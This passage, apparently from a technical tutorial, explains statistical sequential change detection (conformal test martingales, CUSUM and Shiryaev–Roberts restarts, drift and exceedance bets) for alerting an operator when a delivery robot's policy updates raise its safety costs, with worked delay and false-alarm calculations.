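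With **weights of 1**, every gambler gets a full stake, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, so a threshold of γ gives an average run length of at least γ. If the gamblers use the same fixed betting function, the sum of their capital is exactly the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

For the first kind of guarantee, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the weights

w_k = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k),

which sum to 1 and shrink only a little faster than 1/k. The first gambler gets about 24% of the budget, the hundredth 0.046% and the thousandth 0.002%. The sum is therefore always worth at least 24% of a single bet placed at the start, so restarting can never cost much. But if the thousandth gambler had to raise the alarm alone at α = 5%, she would need to multiply her stake almost a millionfold.

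With the Simple Jumper, the operator needs only three running totals instead of updating thousands of gamblers separately after each delivery, because the rules for redistributing and betting apply equally to every unit of money. Before the k-th delivery, she adds w_k/3 to each account and then proceeds as usual.

False alarms can be much rarer than α. In 1,000 simulated streams of 2,000 observations with no change, with α = 5%, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas had three false alarms from a single bet and one from a restarted version. They used the betting function 0.15p^(−0.85), which makes the martingale grow sharply on a tiny p-value but typically lose about 65% of its value on an ordinary observation. Most of the false-alarm risk is therefore at the very beginning, and when the martingale crosses the threshold, it often overshoots by a wide margin.

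With weights of 1, the average run length is at least γ but could be infinite. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas can make it finite by leaving a share ρ of every stake unbet. The total after t episodes is then at least ρt, which forces an alarm by episode γ/ρ. With γ = 10,000 and ρ = 1/2, the robot would get a new calibration within 20,000 deliveries, even if its costs had never changed.

### What γ means for 500 deliveries

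An average run length of 10,000 doesn't by itself make a false alarm unlikely in a trial of 500 deliveries. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives an extreme example in which the average run length is four observations, but the false alarm sounds after the first observation with probability 1/2 and otherwise after the seventh.

The restarted procedures of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas rule this out. With weights of 1, the chance of a false alarm within m episodes is at most

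m/γ.

To see why, suppose the gamblers stop at the alarm or after m episodes, whichever comes first. They have received at most m in total, and all their bets were fair, so the expected amount they hold when they stop is at most m. If the alarm has sounded, they hold at least γ, so the probability of an alarm is at most m/γ. The same argument works for ordinary CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

The chance of a false alarm within m deliveries is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, that limit is 5% over 500 deliveries and 20% over 2,000. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues with γ = 1,000,000, 25% of the false alarms came within 320,000 observations, below the limit of 32%. The formula is less accurate over longer periods and gives no useful limit once m reaches γ.

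Ramdas proves a more general version in which the trial's length may be random and its expected value replaces m. If a trial ends when the robot's battery wears out, and this takes 500 deliveries on average, the limit is still 5%. With conformal p-values, the length may depend on earlier p-values or on unrelated chance events, but not on the costs. He also shows that the operator needs to count only the episodes she measures. If the distance sensor records one delivery in three, a trial of 1,500 deliveries has the same false-alarm limit as a trial of 500 in which every delivery is recorded.

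Limiting early false alarms reduces the chance of immediately detecting a change that is present from the start. Ramdas compares two rules with an average run length of 100 for detecting a rise of one standard deviation in normally distributed data. One has a 1% chance of a false alarm at every observation. The other has a 10% chance at the first observation and about 0.9% at each later one, which breaks the m/γ limit. If the rise is present from the start, the second rule detects it at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the first rule. The second rule is slightly slower for later changes, with a worst-case average delay of 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. An operator who mainly fears a bad update just before deployment might choose the second rule.

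### The fewest episodes an alarm can take

The alarm can't sound until the gambler's wealth reaches the threshold, however bad the new policy is. A linear bet with ε between −1 and 1 multiplies wealth by at most 1.5 per episode, so it needs at least 8 episodes to take wealth from 1 to 20 and at least 12 to reach 100. The Simple Jumper starts with only a third of its wealth on rising costs, so its minimums are 11 and 15 episodes.

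A Shiryaev–Roberts statistic with the same linear bet needs at least 21 episodes to go from 0 to 10,000. It has usually risen after some ordinary deliveries, and from 30 it could reach 10,000 in 15 episodes. A gambler with a plain threshold of 20 starts closer to her alarm, but with ε = −1 she steadily loses money on ordinary deliveries. By a rough calculation, after 60 or 70 such deliveries the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is closer to its alarm than she is to hers.

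Bolder bets lower the minimum number of episodes needed to raise an alarm. The earlier bet with payoffs of 4 and 2/3 can reach 20 in three episodes, and the betting function 0.15p^(−0.85) can reach it in one if the p-value is 0.003. But such a fast alarm doesn't mean much with few calibration episodes. If the twentieth delivery is the costliest so far, its p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.05, so whether it falls below 0.003 is pure luck.

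None of these monitors can replace an emergency stop. If an update made the robot exceed its bound on every delivery, an operator using the linear bet and a threshold of 20 would see it do so at least eight times before the alarm. She would need a separate rule to halt the robot after a single very dangerous delivery.

### Successive policy versions

Suppose the operator makes a new calibration list for each version of the policy and starts a new monitor with a threshold of 20. Each monitor has a false-alarm probability of up to 5%. If the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten versions could reach about 40%.

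She can keep the total at α, even with an unlimited number of versions, by giving the k-th version a budget of α/(k(k + 1)). The first version gets half of α, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. With α = 5%, the thresholds are 40, 120 and 240 for the first three versions and 2,200 for the tenth. With the linear bet, an alarm takes at least 10 episodes for the first version and at least 19 for the tenth. If she knows there will be only ten versions, she can instead use a threshold of 200 for each, and an alarm then takes at least 14 episodes.

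This method suits a robot that gets a new policy every few months. If the robot learns after every delivery, there are no separate versions to divide the budget among, and a single monitor has to cover the whole stream.

An operator who sets the threshold by average run length can keep the same γ after every restart. Vovk proves that restarting a Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM procedure after every alarm keeps the long-run share of observations that trigger a false alarm at or below 1/γ. An average wait of γ between alarms does not guarantee this by itself. In his counterexample, the k-th wait is 1 with probability 1 − 1/k² and (γ − 1)k² + 1 otherwise. Each wait averages γ, but the long waits become so rare that eventually every observation triggers an alarm. Restarted CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures can't behave this way because their bets are fair at every step.

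False alarms also increase with the number of robots. If 100 robots each make 20 deliveries a day and each has its own monitor with γ = 10,000, the fleet could have a false alarm every five days. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so the probability of at least one false detection can't be kept below one. It proposes a class of criteria called "error over patience", which divide the errors by a measure of how long monitoring lasts.

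### Several costs at once

The operator may want to monitor time spent near pedestrians, hard braking and blocked doorways. The simplest method is to divide α equally among the three monitors. If α is 5%, each monitor gets a third of it and a threshold of 60. This is valid however the three measures are related, because the probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the monitors' separate false alarm probabilities.

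Averaging the three monitors' wealths and raising the alarm when the average reaches 20 looks better than splitting α, which requires one wealth to reach 60. Wealth can't be negative, so when one monitor reaches 60, the average is already at least 20. Averaging therefore never raises the alarm later than splitting α, and it may raise it earlier if two wealths rise together.

For bets on the same p-values, such as a linear bet and a bet on spread, averaging is valid and is usually the better choice. For different costs it can fail, because each bet is fair only to a gambler who knows nothing but the p-values of that cost. Suppose three deliveries, in random order, have these costs:

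| Delivery | Time near pedestrians | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| A | low | medium |
| B | medium | low |
| C | high | high |

If the second delivery ranks above the first for time near pedestrians but below it for braking, the first two must be A and B, so the third must be C, which ranks highest on both measures. A gambler who sees only one set of ranks can't work this out. The average combines both sets, so its expected next value may exceed its current one, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas cite work by Choe and Ramdas on how to combine evidence in such cases.

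The operator could instead combine the three costs into one score by a fixed formula and run a single monitor, although a fall in one cost might then offset a rise in another. She could also require agreement between monitors. Vovk and colleagues run three martingales and act when two of them reach 100. The expected number that ever reach 100 by chance is at most 0.03, so the probability that two or more do is at most 1.5%. A threshold of 30 for each would keep this probability to at most 5%. This rule is useful when all three monitors should respond to the same change, but it would miss an update that affected only braking.

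### Choosing γ by weighing the costs

A higher γ means fewer needless recalibrations but a later alarm when exchangeability breaks. The following example balances the two using invented figures.

A recalibration takes the robot out of service for 100 deliveries. Harmful updates happen about once every 2,000 deliveries, and each raises the share of deliveries that exceed the bound from 10% to 30%. The operator considers one exceedance as bad as five lost deliveries. Each delivery between a harmful update and the alarm adds an average of 0.2 exceedances, which is as bad as losing one delivery.

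If the gambler uses the best payoffs for this change, 3 and 7/9, her log wealth grows by about 0.154 per delivery after a harmful update. The alarm then takes about ln γ/0.154 deliveries. False alarms come about once every γ deliveries. For each period of 2,000 deliveries, the total loss is therefore

100 × 2,000/γ + h × ln γ/0.154,

where h is the harm per delivery of delay, here 1. The last column below shows the total if she regards an exceedance as ten times worse, so that h = 10.

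| γ | Lost to needless recalibration | Deliveries until the alarm | Total loss, h = 1 | Total loss, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 45 | 245 | 650 |
| 3,000 | 67 | 52 | 119 | 588 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 619 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 67 | 74 | 678 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 75 | 77 | 751 |

The loss is smallest at

γ = 100 × 2,000 × 0.154/h,

which is about 31,000 for h = 1 and 3,100 for h = 10. The operator doesn't need to know h exactly. If she chose γ = 10,000, her loss would be within about 10% of the minimum in both cases, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. Too low a threshold can be much more expensive, since the loss from false alarms doubles whenever γ halves.

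The result depends more on how well the gambler can exploit the change. If her log wealth grew half as fast, the delay would double at every γ and the best threshold would be half as high. The calculation also assumes that the list already holds many deliveries from before the update. With only 19 calibration deliveries and an update soon afterwards, she might never reach a threshold of 10,000.

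## How quickly drift is detected

With the invented costs of the last example, the alarm came 45 to 75 deliveries after a harmful update. These figures apply when the gambler's wealth is close to its starting level at the time of the update. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts keep it roughly there by topping it up, but a gambler with a plain threshold of 1/α has been losing money since the first delivery and has to win it back before she can raise the alarm.

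### Wealth decay

In that example, the gambler's log wealth falls by 0.116 per delivery before a harmful update and grows by 0.154 per delivery after it. If the update comes after T deliveries, she needs about 0.76T deliveries after the update to get back to a wealth of 1, and about 20 more to reach 20. For T = 1,000, the delay is nearly 780 deliveries, almost all of them spent recovering earlier losses.

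Smaller stakes reduce the problem. A linear bet with stake ε loses about ε²/24 of log wealth per ordinary delivery and gains about εm − ε²/24 per delivery after the change, where m is the fall in the average p-value. Halving the stake cuts the loss to a quarter but the gain only to about half. The table gives rough delays for a shift of one standard deviation (m = 0.26) and a threshold of 20, if the gambler compares new costs only with old ones.

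| Stake | Delay if T = 0 | Delay if T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 205 |
| 0.27 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 133 |

The best stake depends on the time T at which the change comes. A gambler who knew T would stake about √(72/T), and her delay would grow roughly like √T, from 90 deliveries at T = 1,000 to 176 at T = 4,000. Without knowing T, she can spread her money over many different bets. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if the mixture of bets is varied enough, the probability of detecting the change within a delay slightly longer than √(T log T) approaches 1 as T grows.

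Smaller stakes don't help the conditional test, because it makes a deduction from every bet in proportion to the bet's size. A constant bet's loss rate before the change and its gain rate afterwards, net of the deduction, are both proportional to the stake, so their ratio is the same for any stake. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected delay of any constant bet in this test is at least (1 − α) × T × (net loss rate before the change)/(net gain rate after it). For a shift of one standard deviation and 1,000 calibration deliveries, this bound is about 17% of T if the calibration sample has no error of its own.

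Another remedy is to change the betting function. In *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift*, Eliades and Papadopoulos (2024) extend CAUTIOUS, a betting function they had designed for rapid detection in classification streams. They also give each of several classifiers its own martingale and retrain a classifier when its martingale raises an alarm. If one martingale is slow to detect a change, the other classifiers can keep the joint prediction accurate. A robot that runs a single policy lacks this protection against late alarms.

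### Delays proportional to T and to √γ

Choosing the right bet does not prevent a long delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which costs are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and have a density proportional to eˣ afterwards. The gambler knows both distributions and bets with their likelihood ratio. In the p-value convention used here, her payoff is

e^(0.5 − p)/1.042,

which is 1.58 for a p-value of 0 and 0.58 for a p-value of 1. While nothing changes, she typically loses about 4% of her wealth per episode, so after T episodes her log wealth is about −0.041T. The most she can gain from one episode is ln 1.58, or 0.459. Even if every p-value after the change were 0, she would need 0.09T episodes to get back to 1. This is why Bhattacharyya and Ramdas can prove that, for large T, the delay almost certainly exceeds any fixed fraction of T below about 9%.

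The true delay is much longer, because most p-values after the change are far from 0. If the gambler could compare new costs with only the old ones, she would gain about 0.0407 in log wealth per episode and need slightly more than T episodes to recover. The standard test also adds new costs to the list. By a rough calculation, her average log wealth then rises from −0.041T to −0.026T over about T new episodes before falling again. For large T, she would almost certainly never raise the alarm.

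Bhattacharyya and Ramdas place the change at T = √γ and prove that the detection delay of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts is at least a constant times √γ. One of their two examples applies a linear bet to costs that have moved towards the middle of their range. Linear bets can't profit from this change in spread under any alarm rule.

Their other example shows a weakness of the alarm rules themselves. The gambler splits her money equally between a bet on rising costs and a milder bet on falling costs, and never moves money between them. The bet on rising costs loses about 4% per ordinary episode and the milder one about 1%. With γ = 1,000,000, the change comes after 1,000 episodes, by which time the bet on rising costs holds about 4 × 10^(−14) of her remaining money. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts compensate for her past losses but don't change how her money is split, so nearly all of it is still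 in the bet on falling costs. By a rough calculation, the two accounts take about 430 more episodes to become level again, and her total can't grow much before then.

### The shortest possible delay

How fast could any detector be? The answer depends on how different the new costs are from the old ones, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures. If f₀ is the density of the old costs and f₁ the density of the new ones, the divergence is

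D = the average of ln(f₁(C)/f₀(C)) over new costs C.

After the change, a gambler who knows both densities and bets with the ratio of new to old adds the divergence D to her log wealth per episode, on average. Suppose an episode's cost C is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the old mean. If the new mean is d and the spread is unchanged, the logarithm of the ratio is dC − d²/2. New costs average d, so D = d² − d²/2 = d²/2. A shift of one standard deviation gives D = 0.5.

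Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the best achievable delays are, to leading order,

(ln T)/D for a fixed false-alarm probability, and (ln γ)/D for an average run length of γ.

The restarts described earlier explain both formulas. When the gamblers split a single budget, the one who starts just after the change has a share of roughly 1/T, so she must multiply it by roughly T, which takes (ln T)/D episodes. When each gambler has a full stake of 1, she must multiply it by γ.

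For a shift of one standard deviation, these formulas give about 14 episodes for T = 1,000 and about 18 for γ = 10,000. Both formulas are only leading terms, and the first leaves out the threshold of 20 and the exact size of the restart shares. With those included, as in the fourth column below, the gambler who starts after 1,000 ordinary episodes must multiply her stake almost a millionfold rather than a thousandfold.

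| Shift, in standard deviations | Divergence D | (ln T)/D, T = 1,000 | With threshold and share included | (ln γ)/D, γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 221 | 441 | 295 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 110 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 28 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

All these figures apply when the gambler knows the new distribution and old costs far outnumber new ones in the list. For the smallest shift, new costs make up nearly a third of the list by the 441st episode. Accounting for them raises the delay to about 790 episodes.

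The optimality theorem assumes that costs are independent, that the distributions before and after the change are each fixed, and that T grows without limit. To reach the optimal rate without knowing either distribution, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas fit a histogram to the ranks in the latest block of episodes. They then reorder the ranks so that those that have become most common count as the most extreme. The reordering uses only earlier ranks, so the new p-values are still independent and uniform when nothing has changed. They then bet on these p-values using a mixture of fixed betting functions, restarted at every episode.

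The histogram has no effect at any realistic scale. The formula for the number of bins gives it a single bin until about episode 10^111, and with one bin it can't reorder anything. Under an average-run-length guarantee, γ would have to be equally large for the histogram to have a second bin. The lack of reordering matters little to an operator who expects a plain rise in costs, because ranking by cost is already the right order. If the harmful change were a cluster of costs in the middle of the range, she would need another score.

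The simulations use a simpler version, with one bold betting function, 0.15p^(−0.85), and weighted restarts. Normally distributed data shifted by 1.2 standard deviations after T observations, and monitoring continued for another 5T observations. Without restarts, the test detected no changes in 50 streams at each T from 250 to 2,000. With restarts, it detected 28% at T = 250, 86% at T = 1,000 and all of them at T = 2,000, where the median delay was 34.5 observations, compared with a leading term of about 11. The low detection rate at T = 250 is probably due to contamination. This bet needs very small p-values, which become rare when post-change observations are added to a short record.

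### The restarting universal portfolio

Liu and colleagues combine restarts with the frozen list and the tax of the conditional test. Their gambler doesn't know the best way to divide her money among cash and the two extreme bets, so she uses a universal portfolio, a method Thomas Cover published in 1991 for investing in shares.

She can split her money among all possible mixtures of the three assets and keep each mixture's proportions fixed. Mixtures that do well come to hold more of the money, so her overall position moves towards them without a learning rate or other setting to choose. After r episodes, she is guaranteed at least 1/(2r + 1) of what the best fixed mixture would have earned. For 50 episodes that is 1/101, so her log wealth is at most 4.6 below that mixture's.

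A single universal portfolio would still compare itself with mixtures that had been running since the first episode. Liu and colleagues therefore start a new one at every episode k, with a share of the original money equal to

ln 2 × (1/ln(k + 1) − 1/ln(k + 2)).

The shares add up to 1, with 37% going to the first portfolio and about 0.0014% to the thousandth. The portfolio that starts just after a change has lost nothing on earlier bets, and its own bets depend only on the costs observed since the change.

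They prove that the expected delay is at most

(20/Δ²) × (ln(1/α) + ln(T + 3) + 2 ln ln(T + 3)) + (40/Δ²) × ln(40/Δ²) + 192/Δ²,

where Δ, the signal minus the tax, must be positive. T enters only through its logarithm, but the constants are far too large for planning. For a shift of one standard deviation, 1,000 calibration values and T = 4,000, Δ is about 0.22 and the bound is about 16,000 episodes. The median delay in their simulation was 54.

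To detect the change, the portfolio must gain 3.0 in log wealth to reach the threshold, 12.9 to offset restarting and about 5 to offset learning, for a total of about 21. In the simulation, the best constant bet after the change gained about 0.26 per observation, which suggests a delay of about 80 observations.

### Why the log T cost cannot be avoided

Liu and colleagues prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm has to stay below α, no detector can react as quickly to a change after ten years as to one in the first week.

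Deliveries 1,001 to 2,000 can be divided into 100 windows of ten. If nothing changes, the first alarm can fall in only one window, so the probabilities of a first alarm in each window add up to at most 5%, and at least one window has a probability of 0.05% or less. If costs change just before that window and the operator wants at least a 50% chance of an alarm within it, the alarm rule must be at least 1,000 times as likely to sound there under the new distribution as under the old one, based on only ten new costs.

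If T is ten times as large, there are ten times as many windows, and the ratio is 10,000. Evidence from new costs adds up on the log scale at an average of D per episode, so the time needed grows like (ln T)/D. The argument applies even to a detector that knows both distributions. It shows that the delay must be long for some change times between T and 2T, but the detector could still react quickly at a few others.

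A monitor with a fixed average run length avoids this extra delay because it doesn't have to divide one allowed false-alarm probability among all future episodes. Its delay depends on γ instead. The difference is smaller than this suggests. Keeping the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 deliveries at or below 5% requires γ = 20,000, which makes the leading term of the delay 20 deliveries for a shift of one standard deviation. For a restarted monitor whose 5% limit covers all time, the leading term is 28.

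### Experiments with late changes

Liu and colleagues compared their portfolio with the conditional and standard tests on normally distributed data, with 1,000 reference values and 100 runs for each setting. The table gives the median detection delays, measured in observations.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Portfolio, T = 0 | Portfolio, T = 4,000 | Conditional, T = 0 | Conditional, T = 4,000 | Standard, T = 0 | Standard, T = 4,000 |
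|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 54 | 24 | 216 | 31 | 227 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 36 | 13 | 150 | 21 | 168 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 11 | 122 | 17 | 141 |

The portfolio and the conditional test detect a change at the start almost equally fast. After 4,000 ordinary observations, the conditional test takes nine times as long to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the portfolio's delay rises from 22 to 54.

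Lost wealth explains little of this slowdown. At the moment of the change, the median log wealth of every method was between −1 and 0, so the conditional test had little to win back. It limits wealth decay by setting small stakes to zero and placing no bets during a warm-up period. The slowdown comes from Online Newton Step, the rule that chooses the stake, which is designed to match the best constant stake over the whole record. After thousands of ordinary observations, that stake is close to zero, and it takes many new observations for the rule to move away from it.

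The second set of experiments repeated Shaer and colleagues' experiment on corrupted photographs from the ImageNet-C collection, but put clean photographs first. With 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean ones, the portfolio's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the conditional test and 264 for the standard test. Within 100 corrupted images, the portfolio had detected 82% of the changes and the other two had detected none.

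The portfolio was not always the fastest test. At T = 125, one of the older tests was faster for every size of reference set, because the older tests' warm-up had kept them from losing wealth early on. With only 100 reference images, the standard test was faster than the portfolio up to T = 1,000. At T = 1,000, it detected every change with a median delay of 81 images, while the portfolio had a median delay of 91 and missed 8% of the changes within 2,000 images. A small frozen list slows the portfolio, whereas the standard test's list grows with every clean image. The standard test might therefore be the better choice for a robot with 100 calibration deliveries and a harmful update within its first 1,000 monitored deliveries.

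These experiments use synthetic values and image scores, not the costs of a policy. The changes are also large, and an operator would want to know about much smaller ones.

Computing time and memory could matter for a robot that works for years, because the portfolio has to keep track of every restart. Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm processed 12,000 observations in 43 seconds but needed 7.8 gigabytes of memory, and they estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 observations. A robot making 20 deliveries a day would reach that number in less than three years.

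### Gradual drift

A policy that learns after every delivery will rarely change its costs abruptly. Eliades and Papadopoulos distinguish two slower patterns. In gradual drift, each observation comes from either the old distribution or the new one, and the share from the new one grows, as when a robot tries a risky shortcut on more of its deliveries over time. In incremental drift, all observations shift a little at a time, as when a robot passes people slightly closer each day. The average p-value falls steadily in both patterns, so similar arithmetic applies.

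The following estimate for incremental drift is idealised and does not come from the literature. It assumes costs are normally distributed and rise by s standard deviations per delivery, starting with the first monitored delivery. It also assumes the gambler knows the old distribution exactly and always places the best linear bet.

1. At the t-th delivery, the average cost has risen by st standard deviations. For small shifts, the average p-value has fallen by m = st/(2√π).
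2. As before, the best linear bet adds 6m² to her log wealth, which is 3s²t²/(2π).
3. The sum of t² over the first t deliveries is about t³/3, so her log wealth after t deliveries is about s²t³/(2π).

Setting this equal to ln 20 gives the time of the alarm at α = 0.05:

t = (2π × ln 20/s²)^(1/3).

That is about delivery 57 for s = 0.01 and about delivery 266 for s = 0.001. The ideal betting function would replace 2π with 6, which would barely change these figures. The table also shows how a 90% bound has performed by then, and its last column counts the exceedances beyond the one in ten that the operator accepts.

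| Rise per delivery, in standard deviations | Alarm near delivery | Total rise by then | Coverage by then | Extra exceedances before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 | 0.57 | 76% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 266 | 0.27 | 85% | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 1,235 | 0.12 | 88% | 14 |

If drift is ten times slower, the alarm comes 4.6 times later. Coverage has fallen less by then, but the bound has been slightly wrong for much longer, so the number of extra exceedances roughly doubles. Slower drift therefore causes more total harm before the alarm if each exceedance does similar harm, but faster drift is more dangerous if the operator needs a minimum coverage on every delivery.

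Because log wealth grows with the cube of time, the delay grows only with the cube root of the log wealth needed for an alarm. If the drift starts after 1,000 ordinary deliveries and the gambler restarts with the shares that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend, she needs 4.6 times as much log wealth. The alarm then comes 95 deliveries after the drift starts for s = 0.01 and 442 for s = 0.001, about 1.7 times the delays in the table.

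An imperfect reference lengthens the delay further. In the standard test, contamination removes at most half of the signal under steady drift, so log wealth grows at least a quarter as fast. This could raise the delays from 57 to 91 and from 266 to 422. In the conditional test, the gambler can't profit, and cubic growth can't begin, until the drift exceeds the tax. With 1,000 calibration deliveries, the drift must reach 0.14 standard deviations, which takes 14 deliveries at s = 0.01 and 140 at s = 0.001. With 100 calibration deliveries, it takes 44 and 440.

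Liu and colleagues tested three faster drifts using 2,000 reference values. The median detection delays, measured from the start of the drift, appear below next to the idealised estimate.

| Rise per observation | Estimate, T = 0 | Portfolio, T = 0 | Portfolio, T = 4,000 | Conditional, T = 0 | Conditional, T = 4,000 | Standard, T = 0 | Standard, T = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 44 | 65 | 88 | 64 | 179 | 67 | 197 |
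| 0.03 | 28 | 41 | 60 | 43 | 142 | 47 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 31 | 47 | 33 | 126 | 38 | 146 |

At T = 0, the portfolio took about one and a half times as long as the estimate at all three speeds. The extra delay is reasonable given the tax and the unknown direction and speed of the drift. Delays also shorten as the drift gets faster, almost as the formula predicts, but the formula would need testing before use at s = 0.001, because the slowest drift in the experiments was 15 times faster.

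Costs keep rising while the evidence builds up, so even a delay of 88 observations can matter. If these values were episode costs, then for the slowest drift and T = 4,000, the average would have risen by 1.3 standard deviations by the portfolio's median alarm, and a 90% bound would cover only 48% of deliveries. By the conditional test's median alarm, at observation 179, coverage would be 8%.

### What the delay theorems leave out

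Both the optimal rates and the portfolio's delay bound assume a single change from one fixed distribution to another. A learning policy keeps changing, and Liu and colleagues state that their theory does not directly cover gradual or recurring changes. The assumption matters in one of their drift experiments, which included an oracle that knew when the drift began and then used whichever constant bet would earn most by the end of the stream. With a rise of 0.015 per observation and T = 0, the oracle's median delay was 76 observations and the portfolio's was 65. The oracle was slower because the best bet for the whole stream was too large for the early part of the drift, when costs had barely changed.

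If costs only ever rise, comparing the drift with a single jump partly fills the gap. From the k-th delivery of the drift onwards, every cost distribution is at least as high as one shifted by sk standard deviations. A fixed bet on rising costs with a frozen list therefore earns at least as much, on average, as it would after a single jump of that size. The total delay is roughly k plus the delay for the jump, and the operator can choose the k that makes this total smallest. For the idealised gambler, this gives 74 deliveries for s = 0.01 and 344 for s = 0.001, about 30% more than the direct estimates of 57 and 266.

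The comparison fails when costs rise and then fall. A robot might take risks while it explores a new district and become careful again once it knows the streets. Suppose its average cost rises by 0.01 standard deviations per delivery for 40 deliveries, then falls at the same rate. The idealised gambler's log wealth is only about 1.0 at the peak. Even if she matched her bet to every later cost level, her log wealth would be about 2.0 when costs returned to normal. That is a wealth of 7.7, below the 20 needed for an alarm, so she would typically raise no alarm even though the average cost had been above its old level for 80 deliveries.

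## Telling harmful drift from harmless change

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm over a harmless change. In *WATCH*, Prinster and colleagues computed prediction intervals for medical spending that should cover 90% of cases. They tested the intervals on 3,000 new cases and changed the mix of people after the 500th. The intervals covered more than 90% of cases after the change, but the standard conformal test martingale still raised an alarm.

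The operator wants an alarm only if more deliveries now exceed the bound.

### Bets that lose money when costs fall

The operator can start by removing the bet on falling costs, which in the Simple Jumper means dropping the account with ε = 1 and dividing the money between the bet on rising costs and the account that doesn't bet. If an update then lowers costs by one standard deviation, the average p-value rises from 0.5 to 0.76. The bet on rising costs pays 1.5 − p, which now averages 0.74, so the gambler loses money quickly and an alarm becomes very unlikely.

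The false-alarm guarantee also holds when updates improve the policy. If deliveries are independent and each update makes high costs rarer relative to low ones, a betting function that decreases with the p-value has an expected value of at most 1. Ville's inequality then keeps the probability of an alarm at or below α, even though the costs are not exchangeable.

This protection can fail if an improvement is temporary and the list keeps growing. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries at its old cost level and 100 at a level one standard deviation lower, then returns to the old level. The next delivery's p-value would average 0.5 against the old costs alone and 0.24 against the lower ones, or 0.37 against the whole list. A CUSUM monitor could then raise an alarm even though deliveries are no worse than the calibration runs. Comparing new costs only with the calibration costs avoids this.

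One-sided bets also react to increases that don't matter to the operator. If every delivery that used to spend less than 5 seconds near pedestrians now spends 2 seconds longer there, p-values fall and the gambler profits. But these deliveries all stay well below the 11.2-second bound, so the exceedance rate stays the same.

### Betting only on exceedances

The gambler can avoid this by recording only whether each delivery exceeds the bound. If exceedances have a known rate of 10% before a change and a rate of q after it, her best payoffs are q/0.1 for an exceedance and (1 − q)/0.9 otherwise. After the change, her log wealth grows by an average of

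D = q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9)

per delivery. Dividing ln 20 by D gives the approximate delay for α = 0.05, and multiplying the delay by q − 0.1 gives the number of exceedances beyond the one in ten that the operator accepts. The figures below are an original calculation and do not come from the literature. They assume that the change comes at the first monitored delivery and that the gambler knows q.

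| Exceedance rate after the change | Payoff for an exceedance | Payoff otherwise | Deliveries until the alarm | Extra exceedances before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3.9 | 0.68 | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 67 | 7 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.94 | 245 | 12 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1,425 | 28 |

Mild degradation causes more total harm before the alarm than severe degradation. For small changes, D is proportional to the square of the excess rate, so halving the excess rate makes the delay about four times as long and roughly doubles the number of extra exceedances.

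Betting only on exceedances discards information, so detection takes longer. If costs are normally distributed and shift upwards by 1, 0.5 or 0.25 standard deviations, an ideal bet on the exact cost needs about 6, 24 or 96 deliveries to detect the shift, compared with about 10, 51 or 235 for the exceedance bet.

The exceedance bet does better than a linear bet when only the highest costs become more common. If exceedances rise from 10% to 20% and the distribution of costs on each side of the bound stays the same, the average p-value falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. The best linear bet then needs about 200 deliveries, compared with 67 for the exceedance bet.

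The gambler usually won't know q in advance. If she uses the payoffs for 20%, her wealth typically grows only if the true rate is above 14.5%. An alarm is therefore less likely if the rate rises only to 12%, but the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that case.

To extend the guarantee to 12%, she can use payoffs of 0.2/0.12 = 1.67 and 0.8/0.88 = 0.91, which are fair at a rate of 12% and unfavourable below it. The chance of ever raising an alarm is then at most 5% if every delivery has at most a 12% chance of exceeding the bound, given everything that happened before it. The costs don't have to be exchangeable, and the robot may learn after every delivery. But the delay at a true rate of 20% rises from 67 deliveries to 116.

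These calculations assume a known exceedance rate, but a bound set from 19 calibration deliveries has a rate of 10% only on average over calibration samples. About one operator in twelve would have a true rate above 20% from the start. The exceedance bet would probably raise an alarm for such an operator even if nothing changed. She would be wrong to read it as a sign of change, but she would still learn that her bound was too low. If she wants an alarm only for a change, she can use Kuang and Xia's exact odds, though the signal then fades over time.

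She should also record exceedances of the original bound instead of p-values of at most 0.1 from a growing list. A growing list can hide an exceedance, as it did for delivery 29.

As with other bets, late changes take longer to detect unless the operator restarts the bet. With the payoffs for 20%, 100 ordinary deliveries before the change delay detection by about 83 more deliveries.

### Testing whether a change went as expected

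Sometimes the operator knows about a change in advance and has already corrected the bound for it, as she did when she weighted old market costs by 1.8 and old riverside costs by 0.2. She then needs an alarm only if costs change in a way that the robot's new routes, which visit the market more often, can't explain.

WATCH, short for Weighted Adaptive Testing for Changepoint Hypotheses, gives her a test for this. It uses the weighted p-value

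p = (total weight of costs above the new one) + θ × (total weight of costs equal to it),

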